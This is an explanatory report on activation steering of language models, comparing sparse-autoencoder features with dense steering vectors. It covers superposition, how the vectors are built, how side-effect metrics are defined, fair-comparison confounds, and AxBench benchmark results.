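# Does steering with sparse-autoencoder features cause fewer side effects than steering with dense vectors?

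## What are dictionary features and dense steering vectors, and why were features expected to steer more cleanly?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Steering changes some of these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights, so that its output shifts toward a concept, tone or behavior. The usual method adds a fixed vector to the activations. This vector can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of "features" from the model's activations. Many of these features seem to respond to one recognizable concept each. Alternatively, a researcher can collect examples of a concept and compute or train a single vector from them, which is called a dense steering vector.

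Steering with either a dictionary feature or a dense vector can cause side effects, which are changes the user didn't want. For example, a model steered toward politeness might also become vague, make arithmetic mistakes or repeat itself. In 2023 and 2024, proponents of dictionary features had reason to expect fewer side effects from them, because a direction that represents one concept should affect only that concept.

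### Steering by addition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the stream as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer.

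Steering by addition takes the stream at one layer, h, and makes the replacement

h ← h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The remaining layers then process the altered vector as they would any other. The method usually repeats the addition at successive token positions, which, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, lets it influence the whole of a response.

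A little arithmetic shows how one addition can have many effects. Suppose that some component in a later layer responds to the stream along a direction r, so that its input is the dot product r·h. After steering, its input is

r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

The component's input changes by α(r·v), which is zero if r and v are at right angles and otherwise grows in size with α. A steering vector therefore affects every component whose reading direction it overlaps, regardless of the vector's label. Later layers then process these changes nonlinearly, so the same vector can have different effects on different prompts. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* also points out this dependence on context.

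### Why directions overlap

A stream with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but a language model seems to need many more concepts than that. According to the leading explanation, called superposition, the network gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap a little, which works because few concepts are present at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a small network. They trained it to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions and varied how often each concept occurred. When the concepts were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners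 of a pentagon.

The pentagon illustrates steering under superposition. Neighboring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a push of length 1 toward one corner also raises the reading along each of its two neighbors by 0.31. It lowers the reading along each of the two far corners by 0.81. These side effects occur even though the push is exactly along one concept's direction. The overlaps can be far smaller in high-dimensional spaces because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the overlaps are not zero, and the side effects they cause are called interference.

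Superposition would also explain why individual neurons are poor targets for steering. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Increasing that neuron's activation would not promote a single identifiable concept. If meaning lies along directions that span multiple neurons, researchers need a method for finding those directions.

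### Sparse autoencoders

The same rarity that lets a network pack concepts together gives a way to unpack them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states the idea compactly: look for a set of directions such that a sparse combination of them can rebuild each activation vector. An SAE carries out that search by gradient descent. It has two layers. The encoder computes an activation for each feature i,

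zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is the direction along which the feature reads the stream, bᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the stream as a weighted sum,

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

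‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + z_F‖d_F‖)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, so that the SAE represents each vector with few features, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. Other SAEs penalize the number of active features directly, or activate a feature only when its value passes a learned threshold.

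The number of features, F, is the dictionary's width, and sparsity describes how few of them are active on a given token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and no feature represented the rest. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

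The loss has no term for concepts, so a feature gets its name only after training, when a person or another language model reads the passages on which it fires and describes what they have in common. The loss also has no term for the model's output. Bricken and colleagues stated that they did not use downstream effects in training, so those effects could serve as an independent check on the features.

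Each feature has an encoder direction eᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ, and feature steering uses the decoder direction, so v = dᵢ. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that the encoder is a detector, and a good detector may respond to things other than its target to cancel noise. Suppose wedding texts add something along a direction w, and an unrelated disturbance adds equal amounts along w and another direction u. The best detector reads along w − u, because the disturbance then cancels. But steering along w − u would needlessly push the model away from u. The decoder direction is a more natural choice for steering because it is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector.

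### Dense steering vectors

Dense steering vectors are made without a dictionary. They are called dense because they aren't restricted to a single dictionary entry, so they can mix any number of concepts in any proportions. The term can mislead because a feature's decoder direction isn't sparse as a list of numbers either. One feature that Bricken and colleagues examined had sizable coefficients on 27 different neurons.

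The simplest kind is the mean-difference vector,

v = (average of h over examples with the concept) − (average of h over examples without it)

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced the simplest kind of dense steering vector, which uses a single pair of prompts. The method runs the model on a prompt such as "love" and on its opposite, "hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages these differences over many paired prompts that end in contrasting answers. In both methods, the subtraction removes what the two sides share and keeps whatever differs, including differences that nobody intended.

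A linear probe is a classifier that estimates the probability that a text contains the concept,

P(concept | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the w that best separates the examples, and steering then uses v = w/‖w‖. The probe direction inherits the detector's problem from the wedding-and-noise case above. It is the direction that tells the two groups apart most reliably, and that need not be the direction in which they differ.

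Gradient descent can also learn the vector from the model's behavior. With the weights frozen, training searches for

v = the vector that minimizes −Σ log P(yⱼ | xⱼ, h + v)

where the xⱼ are prompts and the yⱼ are responses that show the wanted behavior. Of all the directions described so far, this is the only one whose training looks at what the model writes. That should make it effective. It offers no protection against side effects by itself, since the formula is satisfied with any v that makes the target responses likely, whatever else v does on other prompts.

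All of these methods need examples for each new concept, whereas an SAE takes a lot of compute to train but only has to be trained once, and then supplies millions of directions. Templeton and colleagues considered this one of the main advantages of features, along with the chance of finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. Neither advantage concerns side effects, which were the subject of a separate argument.

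### The purity argument

Bricken and colleagues set out conditions for a good decomposition. People should be able to say what makes each feature fire and how changing it affects later computation, and the two accounts should agree. Together, the features should also explain a good part of what the layer does. If a dictionary met these conditions, they wrote, researchers could "change the behavior of the network in predictable ways" by setting feature values. This is the original form of the purity argument, which holds that a feature that fires on one thing and has a matching effect is a control with one function.

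They decomposed the 512 feedforward neurons of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 features, one of which fired on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Changing the feature's value came close to the ideal of affecting only Arabic text. When they held it at its highest observed value after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, the model generated Arabic script. When they removed the feature from Arabic passages, the model predicted the Arabic characters worse, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share.

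The same experiment also gave reasons for caution. It used a one-layer model, where a feature acts on the output almost linearly because no later layers transform the change. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this might make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models. They also trained a second model from a different random start and found an Arabic feature there too. The two features fired on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the whole vocabulary correlated at only 0.23. Both had similar effects on Arabic tokens, but each also had small effects on many other tokens that looked like noise, which the researchers attributed to interference.

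In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended the argument to a model in public use, Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a feature that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they fixed its activation at ten times the highest value seen in ordinary text, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Fixing a feature's activation amounts to adding its decoder direction with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was. They also steered with a feature for errors in code. At three times its maximum, the model reported an error in a correct program, and at minus five times, it gave the output that a buggy program would have produced if corrected. Templeton and colleagues called feature steering "remarkably effective at modifying model outputs in specific, interpretable ways."

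Anthropic then put the steered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

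The demonstration supports a narrower claim than "surgical" suggests, because a direction can have one specific meaning and still ruin answers to unrelated questions. The replies were about one bridge, not about bridges, cities or the color orange in general. But most replies mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant, and a user who wanted advice on ten dollars did not get any. Anthropic warned that the model might behave in "unexpected—even jarring—ways."

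Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison between features and dense vectors. For seven concepts, they computed mean-difference vectors from the few examples, often only one or two, that had been enough to find the features. The vectors steered about as well as the features for two concepts, but only the features gave useful results for the other five. This is weak evidence that features steer more cleanly, because the comparison tested whether steering worked and didn't measure what else it changed. It also favored features, since feature steering had already succeeded in all seven cases and one or two examples are very few for computing an average. Templeton and colleagues said that dense vectors might do as well or better with more examples, and they left a rigorous comparison to future work.

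An earlier comparison at Google DeepMind gave less consistent results. In 2024, Conmy and Nanda found a single anger feature in the older model GPT-2 XL that was a Pareto improvement on an existing anger vector, meaning that it was better on at least one measure and worse on none. They could only partly interpret a wedding vector, and its SAE reconstruction steered slightly worse than the original.

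### A worked example

An idealized version of the wedding case shows what the purity argument promises. Let w_wedding and w_cheerful be two directions of length 1, at right angles, and suppose the model uses exactly these for the two concepts. Someone collects wedding texts and ordinary texts. The wedding texts have an average value of 1 along w_wedding, and the ordinary ones 0. Wedding texts are also more cheerful than most, averaging 0.7 along w_cheerful against 0.2. Everything else is the same in both groups. The mean difference is then

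v = (1 − 0)·w_wedding + (0.7 − 0.2)·w_cheerful = w_wedding + 0.5·w_cheerful

The vector's squared length is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, of which 0.25, or 20%, is off target. For every unit of wedding, the vector adds half a unit of cheerfulness. If a user steers a model toward weddings while it drafts a condolence letter, the letter will mention a wedding and also become more cheerful. An ideal feature's decoder direction would be w_wedding alone, so steering with it would not change the tone.

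The problem in this example comes from the choice of texts, not from subtraction itself. If the comparison texts had been about birthday parties and graduations, and equally cheerful on average, the second term would have vanished and the mean difference would have been exactly w_wedding. A dense vector can be as pure as a feature when someone knows which contrasts to balance. The dictionary is attractive because it doesn't require that knowledge.

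*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* found that running a steering vector through an SAE to look for such impurities gives misleading results. Steering vectors lie outside the range of inputs for which SAEs are designed. They can also point backward along a feature's direction, but an encoder of the kind described above can only output zero or a positive number. Its decomposition of w_wedding − 0.5·w_sad, for example, would miss the −0.5·w_sad term. The 20% figure, computed on paper, would therefore be hard to measure in a real model.

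### What the expectation assumes

The ideal feature exists only if the dictionary isolates the concept, and doing so does not always minimize the training loss. Take a wedding text whose activation is w_wedding + 0.5·w_cheerful. If an SAE has separate features for the two concepts, each with a decoder direction of length 1, the sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it has one feature along the combined direction, the penalty is proportional to only √1.25, about 1.12, for the same perfect reconstruction. Solemn weddings and cheerful non-weddings favor separate features, because the combined feature reconstructs them badly or only in combination with other features. Which solution has the lower loss depends on how often the concepts occur apart, on λ and on the width of the dictionary. A feature can thus pick up the same correlation that spoiled the mean difference. It can also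 have faults of its own, such as splitting into narrower features or failing to fire where a narrower one fires instead.

The argument also needs later layers to use the decoder direction in the way its label suggests, which reconstruction does not guarantee. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that a feature people can describe well need not be one that the network uses. It also reports that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a high score does not prove that training found the model's own directions. Templeton and colleagues had named this risk in 2024, listing "cases where the downstream effects of features diverge" from what their activation patterns suggest, but said that they had seen no evidence of it. One of their own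 measurements gives slight reason for doubt. On two example prompts, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the output was only 0.12. Strong activation was therefore a poor guide to strong influence, though this does not show that the effects were off topic.

Finally, a large push along the direction has to stay meaningful. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results usually required values outside the range a feature reaches in ordinary text, and that at around a hundred times the maximum the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Two mechanisms probably contribute. First, small overlaps with other directions grow with the push. If a feature has a cosine of 0.05 with another direction, setting it to ten times its normal maximum also moves the stream along that other direction by half of that maximum.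 Second, transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it. If the push is three times as long as the original vector and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks everything the model had worked out about the prompt to 1/√10, or about 32%, of its former size. Any push of that length and angle has this effect, however pure the feature is.

This last point could reverse the purity argument. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed large values because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features would be active together in ordinary text. Real wedding passages contain cheerfulness as well as weddings, and the model may write about weddings more readily when both are present. If w_wedding + 0.5·w_cheerful produced the wanted amount of wedding text at strength 1, a push of length 1.12, while w_wedding alone needed strength 3, then the feature alone would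 affect the tone less but do more harm to everything else.

A fair test compares the side effects of a feature's decoder direction and a dense vector when both produce the same intended effect. The experimenter chooses a measure of that effect, such as the share of replies that mention a wedding, and a target, say 60%. They raise the strength of the decoder direction until the model reaches the target, do the same separately with the dense vector, and then measure how much each has reduced fluency and accuracy on unrelated tasks, and how much unwanted content each has added. Comparing the two at equal strength, or comparing their labels, would not show which does less damage for the same intended effect.

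## How are side effects measured, and what makes a comparison fair?

Researchers comparing a feature with a dense vector can measure the intended effect fairly easily, but no test can detect every unwanted change. They mostly use five kinds of measurement, and each misses some side effects that another would detect.

### Five kinds of measurement

The simplest check is whether the steered model still writes well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses a language model as a judge to rate the fluency of each reply as 0, 1 or 2. The judge can catch the repetition and broken grammar that very strong steering produces. But it is prompted to ignore relevance, so a well-written paragraph about bridges in reply to a question about tax should get a 2. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, token by token, needs no judge. However,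 one word repeated endlessly soon becomes easy to predict and can score well, while good text on an unusual but wanted subject can score badly.

AxBench also has a score for following the user's instruction. The prompt tells the judge to check only whether the reply is on the instruction's topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness," so a reply that gives 17 × 24 as 500 could earn full marks. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran 23 methods through a wider set of tests, including IFEval, which uses a program to check whether replies follow instructions such as a minimum number of words, but not whether they are true or sensible.

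Researchers use tests with known answers to check whether steering has damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning. Yang and colleagues used several, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and MATH (mathematics problems). For MMLU, they only compared the scores the model gave to the candidate answers. The model wrote no reply, so this test misses any damage that builds up over a long one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found that settings that kept accuracy on three benchmarks within a limit could still harm other abilities. Tests can also miss damage in a small model that already does badly on them, because it has little accuracy to lose.

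An SAE can measure side effects even when it isn't used for steering. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, generated short passages with and without steering, ran both sets back through the model, and measured how much the average activation of each of 16,384 SAE features changed. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. However, some of the changes are intended: text about weddings should raise features for flowers and churches, and a count of changed features doesn't separate those from unwanted ones. The method also misses changes that the SAE's features don't represent.

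Finally, researchers can check how consistent a vector's effect is across prompts, since users can't rely on a vector whose effect varies unpredictably. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured how closely the effect in each context resembles the average effect. A consistent effect can still be bad, as it would be if a vector turned every reply into the same gibberish.

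Methods can rank differently depending on the metric, as Yang and colleagues found when they compared damage on eleven metrics. The rate at which a model refused harmless requests had a weak or negative correlation with most of the other metrics. Researchers also can't work out the damage by comparing vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviors in three models, and the similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the side effects. In many cases, steering toward one behavior affected a second, but steering toward the second had either no effect or the opposite effect on the first.

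### Composite scores

To rank methods, researchers usually combine several measurements into one number, and the formula decides which failures look alike. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the judge's scores for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F):

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores, and it is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent reply that fully expresses the concept but relates only loosely to the instruction scores (2, 1, 2), which gives 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If the reply ignores the instruction, the scores are (2, 0, 2) and the overall score is 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore cannot score well with replies that express the concept but ignore the instruction.

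The same rule also gives 0 to a reply with scores (0, 2, 2), which is a good answer without the concept. Suppose two methods each succeed perfectly on ten replies out of 100. On the other 90, the first method has no effect and the second ruins the reply. Both average 0.2. A low AxBench average can therefore come from replies that lack the concept or from replies that steering damaged, and the separate scores are needed to tell which.

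Chalnev and colleagues instead have a judge rate behavior (whether the text meets the steering goal) and coherence from 1 to 10. They average each rating over all the completions, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the two. Because they average first, a method can score above 0 without producing any completion that is both on target and coherent. If half the completions are on target but incoherent and the other half are coherent but off target, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the harmonic mean, computed for each completion, would be 0. However, partial damage lowers the product more. Halving coherence halves the product, while lowering fluency from 2 to 1 reduces a perfect AxBench score by only a quarter.

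A vector that always met its goal and did no damage would still score only 0.64 on the product, because that was the unsteered model's coherence. The product also doesn't measure whether steering makes the model ignore instructions, since the model was only continuing the words "I think". A vector that forced weddings into every passage would count as a success, even though it would be useless in an assistant.

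Yang and colleagues leave the intended effect out of their composite score, which avoids confusing a weak method with a harmful one. They express the loss on each of eleven metrics as a fraction of that metric's range and average the results, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. Averaging can hide concentrated damage. A fall of 55 points on one metric and no change on the other ten gives 0.05, as does a fall of 5 points on all eleven. Gains on some metrics also cancel losses on others. Some weak interventions raised MMLU accuracy, but these gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction.

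### Stability and collateral

Duan measures side effects inside the model, without generating text. The method adds a feature's decoder direction at the last token of a passage and records the change in the logits, which are the model's raw scores for every possible next token. If Δℓᵢ is the change in context i and Δℓ̄ is the average change over n contexts, then

stability = (1/n) × [cos(Δℓ₁, Δℓ̄) + … + cos(Δℓₙ, Δℓ̄)]

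A stability of 1 means that the logits shift in the same direction in every context. If a feature changes the logits by v in two contexts and by −v in a third, the average change is v/3, the three cosines are 1, 1 and −1, and stability is 1/3. Duan also defines an absolute version that ignores the signs of the cosines, and uses it as the main stability measure when testing selected features on new text. In this example it equals 1, even though the feature makes the same words more likely in two contexts and less likely in the third.

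The second formula concerns collateral, meaning changes in other features. Let M be the average number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, and let E be the average length of Δℓᵢ. Then

collateral per unit of effect = M / (E + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A feature that moves 12 others with an effect of 4 scores about 3. One that moves 20 others with an effect of 10 scores about 2, so it counts as cleaner although it disturbs more features.

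The ratio corrects for the size of the intervention, but E includes every change in the logits, wanted or not. A direction that disrupts the model's predictions has a large E, which can make it look clean. Duan counts only features from a fixed panel of frequently active ones, so the ratio misses disturbances to rare features. The ratio can also change with strength, because features that move by slightly less than 0.05 aren't counted until stronger steering moves them past that threshold. At strengths of 0.5 and 1 in GPT-2, features that Duan had predicted to be clean had a lower ratio than those predicted to be messy, but the difference shrank at 2.

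### Why strength must be matched

Comparing side effects can mislead when one method steers more strongly than the other, as results from Yang and colleagues show. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model from Google, on English prompts. SAE features raised the concept score by 0.16, and mean-difference vectors raised it by 0.31. Features lowered the instruction score by 0.15 and fluency by 0.13, on scales from 0 to 2, while vectors lowered them by 0.27 and 0.26. Features therefore did about half as much harm, but they also had about half the intended effect. The combined loss per point of concept gain was 1.8 for features and 1.7 for vectors. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 2.7 and 1.1, in favor of the vectors.

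Even this division is crude, because it assumes that damage grows in proportion to the effect. It is better to vary the steering strength and plot damage against effect for each method. Yang and colleagues did this for their composite, and Wu and colleagues plotted concept scores against instruction scores at 14 strengths. A reader can then pick a level of concept expression and see how much damage each method does at that level. The curves can cross, in which case features might do less damage for small effects and dense vectors for large ones. If one method never reaches the chosen level, the two can't be compared there.

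Another approach is to set a limit on acceptable damage and measure the behavioral gain within it. Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points of lost accuracy on each of three benchmarks, chose the strength with the largest behavioral gain within each limit, and then retested that setting on new questions. To allow for chance, a setting passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the limit. This makes the 1-point limit very strict. If steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval is about one point below zero, so a harmless setting could fail.

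A study can also scale each vector so that it raises the model's loss by the same amount. Chalnev and colleagues used a rise of 0.5 when they measured feature effects. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this multiplies the typical probability of the correct next token by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. Matching the rise in loss is a convenient way to make thousands of vectors roughly comparable. But the intended effect can cause part of that rise, since a model steered toward French will predict English text badly even if its French is perfect.

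Many headline rankings compare each method at its own best composite score instead of using one of these designs, so the methods are matched on neither effect nor damage. The best score also tends to be too high, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favors lucky results. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half. Chalnev and colleagues used the same curve both to find the peak and to report its score.

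Setting α to the same number for two vectors doesn't solve the problem, because the vectors may differ in length and the stream may be larger in one layer than in another. Raj therefore reports relative strength,

η = ‖αv‖ / (average ‖h‖)

so that a push of length 20 in a stream of average length 100 has η = 0.2. Two pushes with equal η can still have very different effects. For this reason Raj also tested random directions of equal length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and directions scaled to disturb the model's unrelated predictions by the same amount. Such controls show whether an effect depends on the chosen direction or would follow from any push of that size.

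### Confounds

Even with matched strengths, a result can depend on choices that have little to do with whether the direction is sparse or dense.

The most important factor in a fair comparison is probably who picked the feature. Wu and colleagues took features and their labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalog in which language models write most of the descriptions. They acknowledged that the limits of these labels partly explain the features' poor results. If a label is wrong, the dense vector is trained on the concept in the label while the feature does something else, so the judge gives the feature a lower score. Even a correctly labeled feature may steer poorly. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents search for features. Many of those they chose for Portuguese distinguished it well from other text, but few reliably steered the model. When steered with one agent's feature for clinical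 symptoms, the model answered a request for a self-introduction with a rambling medical history.

The examples used to compute a dense vector matter just as much. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the replies that contained the concept, while the model to be steered wrote those without it, usually in answer to different instructions. The mean difference between the two sets therefore includes differences in style between the two models, much as the wedding vector included cheerfulness. Yang and colleagues had one model write both replies to the same instruction, which should remove much of this difference in style. A dense vector's poor score in AxBench may be due to the examples as much as the method.

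The choice of steering strengths to test can also determine how methods rank. Yang and colleagues tried 14 strengths for most methods, up to a factor of 5. On Gemma-2-9B, three of the dense methods did best at 5, so their best strength may be higher. Yang and colleagues also used one strength per method for all concepts, which disadvantages a method whose best strength varies widely between concepts. Wu and colleagues let the strength vary by concept.

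The choice of layer can also affect a comparison. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B but only 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B, so a difference between the models' results could come from relative depth as well as size. In Wu and colleagues' tests, stronger steering at earlier layers first raised the concept score and then lowered it, while at later layers the score mostly kept rising.

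An SAE may also come from a different version of the model than the one being steered. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues steered the chat model with an SAE trained on the base model, because no SAE for the chat version was available. They computed the dense vectors from the chat model. If chat training changed a concept's direction, that would put only the SAE features at a disadvantage.

Studies also differ in how much of the text they steer. Duan changes one token position and looks at the next prediction, while Chalnev and colleagues steer every position and score 32 tokens of text. Small errors can accumulate over a longer text, because each odd word becomes part of the input for the next. Sampling rules also matter, because a repetition penalty can hide repetition, one of the most common signs of oversteering. Wu and colleagues used no such penalty, though they noted that other studies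 often do.

Last, the LLM judge makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that a judge asked for one overall rating usually ignored a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction, so they ask three separate questions. To check the judge, they had five people each score 30 steered replies. Yang and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlated with the people's at 0.58, and the people's scores correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people only moderately, but about as well as they agreed among themselves. Averaging over hundreds of concepts removes much of the random error, but not a bias toward one method's style of writing.

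### A checklist for reading a study

- **Effect:** How often did the intended change appear, and was it equally strong for the feature and the dense vector?
- **Damage:** Are concept, fluency, instruction and accuracy scores available separately, or only as a composite?
- **Strength:** Did the researchers compare full curves, or equal damage, or only each method's best score? Was any best strength at the edge of the grid?
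- **Selection:** Who chose the feature, and did anyone check that it steers? Did the dense vector's examples differ only in the concept?
- **Model:** Was the SAE trained on the same version of the model, and at a layer that suits both methods?
- **Output:** Did the model write full replies under steering, or did the researchers measure only its next prediction?
- **Controls:** What did a random direction of the same size do, and did the chosen settings hold up on new prompts?

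## Do dictionary features beat dense vectors in head-to-head benchmarks?

In AxBench, the most thorough comparison to date, SAE features lost to two kinds of dense vector and beat four others. Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025. It covers 500 concepts at each of four sites (layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B). Earlier tests were small. Chalnev and colleagues, for instance, compared methods on nine steering goals.

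### The AxBench contest

Wu and colleagues sampled the concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, so every concept in the test has a feature that supposedly represents it. The dense methods have no ready-made vectors, so for each concept they receive 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, which cost less than a cent to generate.

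For each concept, the steered model then answers ten everyday instructions, such as a request for advice, at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens per answer. Each strength is a multiple of the largest activation found for the direction, so strengths are roughly comparable across methods. Five of the instructions are used to choose the strength and the other five to calculate the score, a harmonic mean that runs from 0 to 2.

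Prompting is one baseline. A second language model writes a prompt instructing the Gemma model to include the concept in its answers, without any change to the Gemma model's activations.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
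| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | – |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Plain learned vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method outscored the SAE feature, with a tie counting as half a win. (These rates come from the paper's own table. Its running text gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for the mean difference.)

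Mean-difference vectors scored 45% higher than features on average, but their lead depended heavily on the layer. They scored about 1.7 times as high at layer 10 of the small model and layer 20 of the large one, but less than 1.2 times as high at the later layer of each model. At layer 31, mean-difference vectors scored 0.158 and features 0.140, with a win rate of 52.2%. The lead shrank because both methods got worse in the later layers and mean-difference vectors fell further.

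The Gemma-2-2B SAEs were trained on the base model but used on the chat model. That mismatch can't explain the gap, because the Gemma-2-9B SAEs were trained on the chat model and the gap at that model's layer 20 is just as wide.

### Dense vectors differ more from each other than from features

The best dense method in the table scored about twenty times as high as the worst, and four of the six scored lower than features. A user who switched from features to a randomly chosen dense method would therefore probably get a lower score.

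PCA (principal component analysis) takes the activations from texts with the concept, subtracts their average, and finds the direction in which the remainder varies most. Subtracting the average removes what the texts have in common, which should include much of the concept. With wedding texts, the resulting direction might separate formal announcements from chatty ones. LAT (linear artificial tomography) pairs activations at random, takes the difference within each pair, and finds the main direction of those differences. Many pairs come from two wedding texts or two ordinary ones, so the result can pick up variation unrelated to weddings.

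The linear probe steered worse than the SAE features, even though it was much better at detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.940, almost the same as the mean difference at 0.942, while the SAE features scored 0.695. This fits the wedding-and-noise example, where the best detector was a poor direction for steering.

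The plain learned vector scored worst of all, although it is trained directly on the model's output. This may be partly because of how the benchmark sets steering strength. Training adds the vector at one fixed length, whereas the test multiplies it by a factor and by its largest activation, which could easily put it outside the range where it works. Wu and colleagues tried scaling the learned vector to length 1, as they did with the other dense methods, but found the scaled vector hard to steer with.

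### How ReFT-r1 is trained

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), Wu and colleagues' own method, is the only one in the table that comes close to prompting on the small model. It learns a single unit-length vector w that has to work as both a detector and a steering direction.

Training first computes a detection score at each token position i,

aᵢ = ReLU(w·hᵢ)

and then averages the k largest of these scores over the text. Call this average m. The method adds the same push at every position:

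hᵢ ← hᵢ + m·w

With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent looks for the w that minimizes

−Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, steered activations) + λ × (sum of the aᵢ outside the top k)

The first term is small when the steered model assigns high probability to the example responses. The second term penalizes detection scores at every position except the k with the highest scores. Suppose a four-token text has scores of 0, 3, 1 and 5, and k is 2. Then m is (5 + 3)/2 = 4, training adds 4w at all four positions, and the penalty is λ × (0 + 1).

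ReFT-r1 differs from the plain learned vector in two ways. It sets the steering strength from the vector's own detection scores, so training and testing use similar kinds of strengths. Its penalty also discourages w from responding throughout a text, much as the sparsity penalty does for an SAE feature. ReFT-r1 is a dense vector in that it uses no dictionary, but it borrows part of the method for making SAE features. SAE features, however, are never trained on the model's output, and that difference seems to matter more for steering than whether a direction came from a dictionary.

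It doesn't need much data. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of examples from 6 to 144 on ten concepts, performance leveled off within that range.

### Damage, or a missing concept?

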